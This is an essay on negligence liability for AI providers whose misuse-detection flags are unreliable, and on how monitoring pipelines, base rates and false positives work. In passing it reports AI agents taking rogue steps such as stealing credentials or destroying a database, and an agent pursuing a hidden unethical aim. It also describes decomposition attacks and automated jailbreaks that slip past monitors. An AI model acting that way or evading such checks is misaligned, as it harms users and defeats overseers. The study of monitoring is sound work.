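# "Should have known" liability for AI providers whose misuse detection is unreliable

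## What "should have known" means and how misuse is monitored

Companies that run AI chatbots scan users' conversations for signs of planned crime and violence. Under "should have known" liability, such a company could have to compensate the victim of a user's violence even if nobody there knew of the plan, provided that a reasonably careful company would have found out. The phrase comes from ordinary negligence law. It does not fit AI companies well because their automated systems check an enormous number of conversations and produce many warnings, most of which flag innocent conversations.

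In a hypothetical case, a man talks to a chatbot about a former employer for several weeks. An automated detector flags his account for possible planning of violence, but nobody opens the alert. A month later he shoots two people at his former workplace. Both survive, learn of the alert and sue. Their lawyers argue that the company had the warning in its own files. The company replies that it had thousands of alerts like this one, nearly all of them false.

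The company is a provider, meaning it makes an AI model and runs it for users, so it can see their requests. The man's use of the model to plan harm to others is misuse, and the automated signal on his account is a flag.

### The elements of negligence

Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. In the United States it is mostly state law, which judges have developed case by case. In *Knapton Ex Rel. E.K. v. Monk* (2015), a dog-bite case, the Montana Supreme Court gave the usual list of what an injured person must prove: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal connection between the breach and the injury, and damages. The injured person must show only that the claim is more likely true than not (Choi, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, 2024).

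Duty is the obligation to take care towards someone, and the judge decides whether it exists. In most negligence cases nobody disputes it, since people owe one another a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks. The two survivors would have a harder time establishing a duty because the gunman caused their injuries. Courts often find no duty to stop a third party from doing harm, with exceptions such as custody over the dangerous person or conduct that made the danger worse. The provider's lawyers would probably begin by arguing that it had no such duty.

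Breach means falling short of what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the defendant's position. The test is objective, and a jury usually decides whether the defendant met it. Choi points out that a developer could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, and that following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry is careless. Reasonable care does not, however, require cutting-edge research that few people have put into practice. In the survivors' case, the breach would be leaving the alert unopened, or perhaps employing so few reviewers that alerts go unopened.

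Causation has two parts. First, the survivors must show that they would have escaped injury but for the provider's carelessness. This is far from obvious, because a reviewer might have read the conversations and seen nothing alarming, or might have closed the account of a man who already owned a gun. Second, they must show that the link between carelessness and injury is not too remote. A third party's crime can break the link if the defendant could not have foreseen it. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) think that AI companies will struggle to call misuse unforeseeable when they and outside experts publicly warn of it. They add that some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, and expect that states may divide over AI in the same way.

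Damage is the simplest element here, since gunshot wounds plainly qualify. But requiring damage limits the law's reach. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but has not committed negligence. Likewise, a provider that ignores a thousand flags has not committed negligence if the people flagged never hurt anyone.

Knowledge affects the listed elements without being one of them, because what a careful company would have done and what it could have foreseen both depend on what it knew or could have learned.

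### Degrees of knowledge

The law recognizes several degrees of knowledge. The highest is actual knowledge, which means awareness of the fact itself. The US Supreme Court read this term literally in *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020). Christopher Sulyma, a former Intel employee, sued over how the company's retirement plans had invested his money. Federal law gave him three years to sue from the date when he had "actual knowledge" of the alleged breach. Intel's plan administrators had sent him notices describing the investments, and he had visited the website that hosted many of them, but he did not remember reading them. The justices held unanimously that receiving a document does not necessarily give a person actual knowledge of its contents. They contrasted this with constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to someone who failed to learn what a reasonably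 diligent person would have learned. *Sulyma* interpreted one statute's filing deadline and does not govern a shooting victim's claim, but a misuse flag that an AI provider received and never read resembles Sulyma's unread notices.

Wilful blindness is nearly as blameworthy as actual knowledge, and courts commonly accept it as a substitute. Under the leading case, the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The defendant in that case, a Hong Kong manufacturer, met both requirements. It copied a French company's deep fryer, deliberately choosing a foreign model that carried no US patent markings, and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The lawyer did not find the French company's patent and advised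 that the fryer infringed none of those he had found.

The same opinion separates wilful blindness from two lesser kinds of fault. A reckless defendant knows of a substantial and unjustified risk of wrongdoing and goes ahead. A negligent defendant "should have known of a similar risk but, in fact, did not". Proving wilful blindness or recklessness requires evidence of what somebody actually believed, such as an email or testimony, while proving negligence requires evidence of what a careful person would have noticed.

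"Reason to know" sounds almost identical to "should have known", but it is a separate standard that falls between recklessness and "should have known". Section 12 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, distinguishes the two. Judges don't have to follow the Restatement but often do. A person has reason to know a fact when they already have information from which a reasonable person would infer it, or would think it probable enough to act on. A person should know a fact when they owe someone else a duty to use reasonable diligence to find out, and would have found out by doing so.

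Both phrases can therefore describe a person who did not know. They differ on whether that person had a duty to investigate. In the Montana case, a landlord named Johnson had rented her house to a family with several dogs of pit bull ancestry. One of the dogs bit a neighbour's daughter in July 2011 and her sister in October. The neighbours argued that Johnson "should have known" that the dogs were vicious. The Montana Supreme Court said this was the wrong standard, because the rule for landlords is "reason to know", which considers only the facts Johnson already had. Nobody had told her of the first bite before the second happened, and the dogs had always been affectionate with her, so she won without a trial. Under a "should know" standard, the neighbours could have argued that Johnson, who visited two or three times a month, should have asked next door whether the dogs had caused trouble.

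Survivors who argue that an AI provider "should have known" need not prove that it knew of the plan, but they would have to establish that it owed them a duty to investigate and that a competent investigation would have uncovered the plan. A detector that is often wrong makes the second point harder to prove, because it might also have misled a careful reviewer. "Reason to know" involves no duty to investigate, but it requires the provider to have better information to begin with. Under the Restatement, if the defendant has superior intelligence, the test is what a person of that intelligence would infer, so a provider with a staff of threat analysts may have to draw conclusions that a landlord would not.

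Applied to the flagged account, the standards come out as follows.

| Standard | What would have to be true of the provider |
|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | An employee read the conversations and understood that the man was planning an attack |
| Wilful blindness | Managers believed that he probably was, and told staff to leave the alert closed |
| Recklessness | Staff knew of a substantial and unjustified risk that he would attack, and did nothing |
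| Reason to know | Staff held information from which a reasonable person would have inferred the plan, but did not infer it |
| Should have known | Nobody had looked, but the provider owed the victims a duty to look, and a careful look would have revealed the plan |

The order of the middle rows is approximate because the list combines a patent case with the Restatement, and courts and lawyers often use the terms loosely.

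Knowledge of misuse can also be general or specific. Every large provider knows in general that some of its users misuse its service, while specific knowledge concerns a particular user or act. In *Tiffany v. eBay*, the jeweller complained that eBay knew sellers were offering counterfeit Tiffany goods on its site. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2010 that general knowledge was not enough to make eBay liable for the sellers' trademark infringement, and that eBay needed some contemporary knowledge of which particular listings were infringing. The standard in copyright is now even stricter. Crouch reports in *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) that the Supreme Court held in March 2026 that an internet service provider is not liable merely because it knows of its users' infringement and continues to serve them. Neither decision concerned physical injury or negligence, but they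 show why a flag is legally valuable to a plaintiff, since it attaches suspicion to one account.

### How a provider monitors for misuse

A flag's value as evidence of knowledge depends on how the provider produced it. Monitoring usually runs in stages, each examining fewer conversations than the last, but more closely. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes such a system for ChatGPT.

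A model can refuse some harmful requests before any monitor is involved. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still answering neutral questions about violence for historical or educational purposes. A refusal happens within the conversation and need not alert anyone at the company.

Providers run automated detectors alongside the model. The most common is a classifier, a program that scores how strongly a text resembles a forbidden category. Providers also use blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Hash matches and classifier scores are very different evidence. A hash match means the file is almost certainly one that someone has already identified. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent to the US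 clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching (Anthropic, 2026). Planned violence has no equivalent library of known material, because each plan is a new text, so providers have to rely on classifier scores.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) breaks a monitor into the part of the conversation it has access to, how often it checks, and the scoring function, which gave a rating from 1 to 10 in the paper's tests. A score becomes a flag when it crosses a threshold, which the provider sets to suit the number of false alarms that human reviewers can handle. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real misuse that the monitor flags. The base rate is the share of all users or conversations that involve misuse. Lowering the threshold normally raises recall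 but lowers precision, and a low base rate reduces precision even for a good detector. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark built to study it.

In many dangerous conversations, no single message warrants a flag. A user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, which researchers call a decomposition attack. The harmful examples that Pramod and colleagues used had three to thirteen parts, with a median of seven. Providers therefore try to combine signals across a long conversation or a whole account. OpenAI says that a message that seems harmless on its own may be part of a more worrying pattern, and that it has improved ChatGPT's recognition of such patterns.

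Combining signals also makes it harder to tell when the warning arrived. In one of the researchers' transcripts, an AI agent carrying out its user's requests drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker only at message 68. A flag at the first message would have been a guess, and one at message 71 would have come too late to prevent the harm. When the harm came in pieces, the 17 monitor configurations the researchers tested were generally poor at raising their first flag within the useful interval. A court trying to decide when a provider had reason to know would face the same problem with a real conversation, with the added distortion of hindsight.

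A provider can have a second, slower model check the classifier's alarms before a person reviews them. OpenAI lists reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, among its detection tools. Pramod and colleagues tested a system in which one model extracts quotations from a conversation and another scores them. A second check can dismiss obvious false alarms, such as a horror story that the classifier mistook for a threat. It can also dismiss a true alarm before any person sees it, in which case the provider's only "decision" about a dangerous user is automated.

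Human review follows automated detection. At OpenAI, trained staff look at the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They decide whether it breaks the rules or indicates that the user may carry out violence, whether it needs a more detailed review, or whether they can dismiss it as low risk. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Human review is the most important stage for the law because it is usually the first at which a person sees the facts.

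Depending on what reviewers conclude, providers can warn a user or suspend or close the account. OpenAI also tries to find the user's other accounts and stop new ones. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Those bans cover every sort of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so they can't be used to estimate the number of dangerous people. Providers refer users to the police much less often. OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases more deeply and notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to ...". It says it applies the criteria flexibly because a user may never state the target, means and timing.

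Each stage leaves records that the survivors' lawyers would want. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of business customers' traffic for up to 30 days, including prompts, responses and classifier outputs. For both consumers and business customers, Anthropic's stated limits are two years for flagged conversations and seven years for classifier scores. A provider can therefore hold a score for years after deleting the text that produced it. If a lawsuit comes after the text is deleted, the plaintiffs may be able to prove that a flag existed, but neither side can show what a reviewer would have read.

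### Where a provider sees little or nothing

All this assumes that the provider processes the conversation on its own computers and stores it for a while. Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. Automated checks still run, but on one interaction at a time. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that would look for patterns across interactions while the content stays in storage that the customer controls or is encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI would receive the category and severity of an alert, but its staff could not open the underlying conversation even after a flag. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI retains for manual review. By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention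 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic requires business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days' retention.

Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want zero retention. Legally, however, it leaves the provider with a flag that it cannot verify on its own, while the customer holds the facts that would confirm or refute the flag. Whether a provider might prefer that position depends heavily on the liability rule.

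A developer can see even less of how its model is used when the model runs on another company's cloud. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure service, monitors for abuse there itself. It emails the customer when it has confirmed abuse and usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem. Some customers with highly sensitive data can ask Microsoft not to store their prompts or submit them to human review. The customer is generally a business with its own users, so one company may know who typed a message, another may have flagged it, and a third may have built the model.

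Every request to a hosted model goes to the provider's servers, but a downloadable model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone can copy and run on their own machine. The developer of a downloadable model therefore receives no requests to scan and has no account to close. It can know in general that people misuse its model, and it may learn of a particular case from the news or the police. The argument that it "should have known" because it should have read a flag does not apply, so a plaintiff would have to challenge the decision to release the model instead.

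### The questions that a flag raises

The two survivors are in about as strong a position as plaintiffs could hope for, because the model was hosted and the provider has a flag on file. Their lawyers still have to show when the provider knew. That could be when the classifier produced the score or when the alert reached the queue, though on the reasoning of *Sulyma* an alert that nobody opened would not by itself amount to awareness. "Reason to know" fits better, but a court would have to decide whether a company "has" information that sits unread on its servers, and whether a type of alert that is usually false would lead a reasonable person to infer anything. If either answer is no, the survivors need a duty to investigate, owed by the provider to strangers who may never have used its product. If a court recognises that duty, someone must still decide how many false alarms a careful company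 has to read to find the true one, and what it may do to the innocent people whose conversations it reads.

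## How often a misuse flag is right

In the hypothetical case, the provider told the survivors that it had thousands of alerts like the one on the gunman's account and that nearly all of them were false. The same would be true of almost any detector, even a very accurate one, because people planning a shooting make up a tiny share of chatbot users.

### Why most flags are false

Two rates describe how good a detector is: its recall and its false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent users that it flags. Neither rate tells a reviewer how likely it is that the flagged account on the screen belongs to someone dangerous. That probability is the detector's precision, which also depends on the base rate. The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

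precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all users whom the detector flags correctly, and the denominator is the share whom it flags at all.

Suppose that a provider has 100 million monthly users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence, and that its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These figures are assumptions that keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates for a real provider. The detector flags 90 of the 100 planners and about 100,000 of the other users. Precision is therefore 90 out of 100,090, or about 0.09%. A reviewer who opened the alerts in random order would see about 1,100 innocent accounts for every planner.

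A detector that wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand can still be wrong about most of the people it flags if the misuse it looks for is rare enough. Most people would expect its flags to be right far more often, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor AI agents, illustrates the problem with a much more common kind of misuse. If 8 of 100 queries are malicious, a detector that is right about 90% of the malicious ones and 90% of the harmless ones will flag about 7 malicious queries and 9 harmless ones, so only 44% of its flags will be right. The 8% is a rough figure for malicious queries of every sort, and people planning to kill someone are far rarer, so an equally accurate detector looking for them would be right less often.

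The flag in the 100-million-user example is nevertheless strong evidence. It multiplies the odds that a user is a planner by 900 (90% recall divided by a 0.1% false-positive rate), from one in a million to about one in 1,100. In the survivors' lawsuit, their lawyers could therefore say accurately that the alert raised the odds that the man was dangerous 900-fold, and the provider's lawyers could say just as accurately that he was still almost certainly harmless. For a flag to be right half the time at the same recall, the detector could flag only 90 innocent people out of 100 million, a false-positive rate of 0.00009%.

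A second check can raise precision considerably. If it keeps 80% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, 72 planners and 2,000 innocent users remain flagged, and precision rises to about 3.5%. But the check also dismisses 18 planners whom the detector caught, which brings the number missed from 10 to 28. Keeping only 2% of the false flags is also harder than it looks, because the innocent people who reach a second check are those whose conversations resembled a plan for violence. A model that clears 98% of ordinary conversations might clear far fewer of theirs.

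The least certain input is the number of planners. With 1,000 of them among the 100 million users, the detector's precision would be about 0.9%, and with 10 it would be about 0.009%. Any published precision figure likewise depends on how much misuse the testers included. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that watch AI coding agents for "rogue" steps such as stealing credentials or destroying a database. The best monitor, a language model that judged each step in context, caught 95.4% of 108 rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of 108 clean ones. The paper calculates that its precision would be 60% if 8.1% of runs were rogue, the rate in the study's larger collection. It calls that rate realistic, but also says the test cases had to be generated partly because genuine rogue events are too rare for statistical evaluation. If one run in 10,000 were rogue,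 the same monitor's precision would be about 0.17%.

| Share of cases that are real misuse | Precision of the best monitor in Felicia and colleagues' test (recall 95.4%, false positives 5.6%) | Precision of the assumed detector (recall 90%, false positives 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 8.1% | 60% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 15% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17% | 8.3% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0017% | 0.09% |

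*StepShield* tests misbehaving agents rather than dangerous users, so the lower rows of its column are only arithmetic and do not predict how well such a monitor would find planners. Its false-positive rate is also uncertain, because six false alarms in 108 clean runs are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 12%.

The same test included a much cruder monitor, a list of 847 text patterns. It caught 86% of the rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the clean ones. At a base rate of 8.1%, its precision was 8.9%, so a flagged run was barely more likely to be rogue than a run picked at random.

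### Setting the threshold

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) measures what a provider gains and loses by moving its threshold. The paper describes a probe that looks for hacking in sessions with Beam, a model made by the researchers' employer, Reflection AI. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text, so it needs much less computation than having a second model read every conversation. The researchers ran the probe on 6,282 recorded sessions, 2,828 of which contained something harmful.

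At a high threshold, the probe caught 80.2% of the harmful sessions and flagged 0.98% of the harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it caught 94.1% and flagged 5.44%. At those rates, in the assumed population of 100 million users with 100 planners, the high threshold would flag 80 planners and 980,000 innocent people, and the low one would flag 94 planners and 5.4 million innocent people. That is about 320,000 more false flags for each of the 14 extra planners. The probe was not built to find violent people, so these figures only illustrate how false flags increase as a detector catches more planners. The increase is usually this steep because the cases that a strict detector misses look a lot like innocent ones.

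The right threshold for a misuse flag depends on the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that it knew its filters would block many legitimate biology questions and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. A false positive there meant that a less capable model answered a scientist's question, which is annoying but much less serious than a police visit. A threshold that is sensible for blocking an answer could therefore be reckless for reporting a person. How a careful provider should respond to these unequal harms is a question for the law of breach.

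### What recent tests measured

A detector's false-positive rate also depends on the harmless traffic it screens. Alfano and colleagues kept the probe's two thresholds constant and ran it on different kinds of harmless traffic.

| Harmless traffic | Flagged at the high threshold | Flagged at the low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3,217 coding sessions by real users | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Artificial sessions from the researchers' own testing system | 0.21% | 2.48% |
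| Sessions recorded in deployment | 1.32% | 6.93% |
| 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity | 2.00% | 5.73% |

At the low threshold, the probe flagged recorded deployment sessions about twelve times as often as coding sessions. It flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary programming, presumably because defending a computer and attacking it involve much of the same vocabulary. Some innocent users are therefore falsely flagged more often than others. For violence, these would probably be crime novelists, people who have just lost a job or a marriage, and victims describing what someone did to them.

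Longer sessions also give a detector more chances to go wrong. The coding sessions ran to as many as 1.02 million tokens (word fragments), and the probe scored every one. The researchers sorted the sessions into six bands by length. Beyond 128,000 tokens, their probe raised fewer false alarms than two other probes they trained for comparison, but the margins of error were too wide to support finer conclusions, because 0.56% of 3,217 sessions is only 18 sessions to spread over six bands. One of the language models they tested as a rival monitor flagged none of the 3,217 sessions at either threshold. Even so, the researchers calculate that its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.12%, which would mean 120,000 people among 100 million users. A test would have to include millions of innocent conversations to confirm the rates needed for rare misuse.

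To find attacks that the probe missed, the study also used an automated attacker from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The attacker rewrites its requests until one works, and 8.27% of its attempts against Beam succeeded. The researchers replayed the successes with the probe switched on, at the low threshold, and found that only 0.56% of all attempts would have both succeeded and escaped a flag. By that measure, the probe caught more than nine in ten successful attacks. But for 16 of the attacker's 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack went unflagged. A determined user needs only one, so a detector's recall can be much lower for persistent users than for single attempts. The attacker also got no information about which attempts the probe had flagged. A user who had that information, for instance because the provider kept blocking them, could adapt.

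The timing of a flag also matters, because a flag raised after the harm mainly helps a plaintiff. The main test included 2,828 harmful sessions. The probe first raised an alarm before the first harmful passage in 279 of them, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795. It raised no alarm in the other 168.

All these rates depend on which sessions were labeled harmful, and in this study a language model did the labeling. When its answers to a series of policy questions didn't settle whether a passage was harmful, it left the passage unlabeled, and the researchers excluded it from the scoring. This probably makes the probe look better than it would on real traffic, where reviewers can't skip the hard cases. Labeling errors may also make the probe look worse than it is. When the researchers read some of the passages that were labeled harmless but that the probe had flagged within harmful sessions,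 many appeared harmful to them.

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, which appeared in October 2026, used a still more artificial collection of about 6,200 transcripts that one language model completed from existing test cases. Their best monitors reached an AUC of about 0.95 on harmful requests split into innocent-looking parts, and of 0.99 on prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent reads. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect.

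An AUC of 0.99 is almost no guide to precision, because AUC is based on comparing one harmful transcript with one harmless one, regardless of how common each is in real use. The paper also reports recall, but at thresholds that allow monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. That rate is normal in monitoring research, which aims to compare methods, but for a service with 100 million users it could mean ten million false flags. The paper cautions against taking its AUC figures as proof that such monitors are ready to control real traffic, or good benchmark performance as evidence of robustness against a deliberate adversary.

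Whether a flag is right depends on what the provider is trying to detect. One of the benchmark's tests used transcripts in which a user makes a harmful request and the AI agent refuses. Most of the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of these transcripts. The benchmark counts these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful, which makes sense for a provider that wants to stop its model from helping criminals. But a provider that wants to identify dangerous users may have good reason to look at someone who asked for help with a crime, even if the agent refused, and the survivors' lawyers would certainly say so. A false-positive rate measured for the first purpose therefore can't simply be applied to the second.

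### Error rates of classifiers in use

Laboratories have published some figures from their own traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation of Anthropic's classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that takes little compute screens all traffic, and a more powerful set of classifiers examines only what the probe flags. In an earlier version of this two-stage design, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage. Frequent false flags are acceptable at the first stage because they lead only to a closer look. The final system flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation.

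Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries over one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is the best published figure of its kind. According to the paper, it is the share of all traffic that the system flagged in a "shadow" deployment, running alongside the live service. Nobody first sorted that traffic into harmless and harmful, so the figure isn't exactly a false-positive rate, though the two will be nearly the same if almost nobody asks for help with nerve agents. The figure also doesn't show what share of the flags were correct, which is the system's precision.

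It is also a rate per exchange, while the 0.1% in the 100-million-user example is a rate per user. If a user has 200 exchanges with a chatbot in a month, and each has an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag that month is about 9.5%. In reality, false flags cluster on certain users, such as chemists, so fewer people would receive them and some would receive many. A provider that wrongly flagged only one innocent user in a thousand each month would be doing very well, but by the same calculation, that would require a false-positive rate of about 0.0005% per exchange.

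False-positive rates also add up across detectors. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company can run several classifiers at once, each looking for one kind of harm. Ten classifiers that each wrongly flagged a different 0.05% of traffic would together flag 0.5%. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns customers that content the user didn't type can also trigger a flag, because the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. For example, someone who asks for a summary of a news article about a massacre puts violent text into the conversation without expressing any violent thought.

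Averages over all traffic hide a filter's effect on people who use a model for sensitive work, so outside testers can get very different results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5 through its ten tests, the safeguards handed roughly 8% of the tasks to an older model, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

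A published rate can depend heavily on what counts as a flag. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a detector that can allow a message, deny it or refer it to a human reviewer. If referrals count as flags, the detector's false-positive rate is 11.70% and its recall is 94.77%. If only denials count, the same run has a false-positive rate of 1.51% and a recall of 0.80%. A provider that refers violent conversations to reviewers could quote either pair of rates in court.

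### Bans, appeals and reversals

Figures on banned accounts look like a better guide, because a ban comes at the end of the process and the user can appeal it. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. Its totals for the first half of 2026, given in the previous section, are much higher.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
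|---|---|---|
| Bans | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The last row would mean that more than 99.6% of the 2026 bans were right only if every user who did not appeal deserved the ban. If those users were wrongly banned at the same rate as the users who appealed, about 10.6% of the bans were mistakes. Neither assumption is plausible, because some innocent people open an account with a competitor instead of appealing, and someone running hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to contest each closure.

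A ban can also be correct without having anything to do with violence. Anthropic's published totals include bans for breaching its commercial terms and for use from unsupported regions, and they don't break bans down by reason. They also don't show why bans rose almost eightfold between the two periods while the success rate of appeals tripled. Anthropic may have become less careful or more willing to admit mistakes, or it may have started banning a different kind of user.

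### Why nobody knows the recall

A provider can estimate its detector's precision by having people review a sample of the flags. Microsoft says that Bing tracks precision, recall and error rates for its automated filters, and that human reviewers oversee the figures. Recall is much harder to measure for rare misuse, because the provider would have to know which cases the detector missed.

The obvious way to estimate how many planners the detector misses is to review a random sample of accounts it did not flag. In the 100-million-user example, the 10 missed planners are among about 99.9 million unflagged accounts, so reviewers would have to read about ten million accounts to expect to find one. They would also have to recognise the planner, and they would invade the privacy of nearly ten million innocent people.

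Providers can instead test a detector with artificial attacks, as Reflection AI did. Anthropic's testers spent over 1,700 hours trying to break its weapons classifiers and found one high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts. This shows that the system is hard to beat with methods the testers thought of, but not what share of real attempts it catches. A third source is news of real attacks. Investigators may find the attacker's conversations, and the provider can then check whether its detector flagged them. But these cases leave out people who planned an attack and gave up, as well as attackers whose use of the chatbot never came to light.

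Even a conscientious provider may be unable to tell whether its detector catches 90% of people planning attacks or 30%. Survivors who sue, arguing that a better detector would have caught the gunman, will have similar difficulty proving it.

### Recognising violent content and predicting violence

Most of the measurements so far concern content, such as whether a message contains instructions for a bomb. Two people applying the same policy can usually check each other's answer by reading the message. Whether its author will hurt someone depends on the future conduct of a person the reviewer has never met. A thriller writer may produce the most alarming text on the service, while a gunman may ask only when a building opens and how long a court order takes to come into force. OpenAI has acknowledged that a user may never state the target, means and timing.

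*PreAct-Bench* measures a version of the gap with AI agents. Its 1,000 test cases come in pairs that share a task, one honest and one with a hidden unethical aim. In one example, an agent handling university admissions publishes the criteria, revises how much each counts and discusses which applicants suit which staff. Each step is defensible on its own, but together they make it easier to favour particular candidates. The monitor is given only the steps before the first openly unethical act and must predict whether such an act will follow.

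The researchers scored monitors by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Flagging everything would score 0.667 on this test, since half of the cases are unethical. Human readers averaged 0.907, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken, scored 0.815. Three "guardrail" models, which specialise in classifying unsafe text, scored only 0.175 to 0.261 because the cases contained hardly any unsafe text.

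The researchers then asked how the monitors would do if only 8% of cases were unethical. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical cases. Google's Gemma 3 27B missed 14%, but about two thirds of its flags would have been wrong. No model in that comparison caught at least three quarters of the unethical cases while keeping at least 70% of its flags correct, a standard the researchers call lenient.

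Predicting human violence is probably even harder. In the AI-written test cases, each unethical case had a hidden aim from the start for the monitor to detect. But a man who fantasises about revenge in March may not form a plan until May, or ever. Later events don't always show whether a flag was right. If the provider closes his account or the police visit him, and no attack follows, the flag may have been false or it may have prevented a shooting.

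## When an automated flag counts as the company's knowledge

The survivors still have to show that the provider, not just one of its computers, had the information in the alert on the gunman's account, however useful that alert is as evidence. Because a company has no mind, the law treats it as knowing what certain people who work for it know.

### Whose knowledge belongs to the company

Lawyers call the basic American rule imputation. Under section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), another of the American Law Institute's summaries, a company has notice of any fact that matters to an employee's duties and that the employee knows or has reason to know, even if the employee told no one. If a reviewer whose job is to look for threats reads a plan for a shooting and closes the file, the provider has notice of the plan. It may not have notice if an engineer comes across the same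 conversation while repairing a storage fault, because looking for threats is not part of the engineer's job. The rule makes an exception for employees who act against the company, such as a reviewer who hides the file because the user is a friend.

A negligence claim does not always require imputing an employee's knowledge to the company. An employer is liable for its employees' carelessness at work, so if the provider owed the survivors a duty and a reviewer carelessly misjudged the conversations, the survivors could sue over that mistake without proving what the company as a whole knew.

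English law, especially in criminal cases, has traditionally looked for a "directing mind", someone senior enough to count as the company itself. The Privy Council relaxed this approach in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). Two of Meridian's investment managers had bought a large stake in a New Zealand company without telling the board, and a statute required investors to disclose such stakes once they knew of them. The judges held that Meridian knew what the two managers knew, since otherwise a company could escape the statute by keeping its board ignorant. The Supreme Court of Canada also considered the purpose of the rule at issue in *Aquino v. Bondfield Construction Co.* (2024). A court applying this reasoning to an AI provider could well treat the review team's knowledge as the company's, because no director would read the alerts.

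In a large company, the relevant facts may be spread among several employees. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) concerned a customer who made 31 large cash withdrawals, each time giving one teller several cheques that were individually under $10,000 but totalled more. The bank had to report cash transactions above $10,000 and did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, and the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved that instruction. Under this "collective knowledge" doctrine, a provider might be treated as knowing of a user's planned attack if one reviewer had read about the user's grudge and a support agent handling a billing complaint had later seen the user's photograph of a rifle.

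Critics object that the doctrine can make a company guilty when no individual was. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein's *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) argued that the bank's case is better understood as wilful blindness, and the First Circuit did rely partly on evidence that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties. Courts are more willing to combine the facts that different employees knew than to combine their states of mind. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to apply the doctrine to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud on the government, because doing so would impose heavy penalties for a loose kind of constructive knowledge that the statute does not cover.

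None of this helps the survivors if nobody opened the alert, because the doctrine combines what employees know, and no employee knew what the alert contained.

### Whether software output can be knowledge

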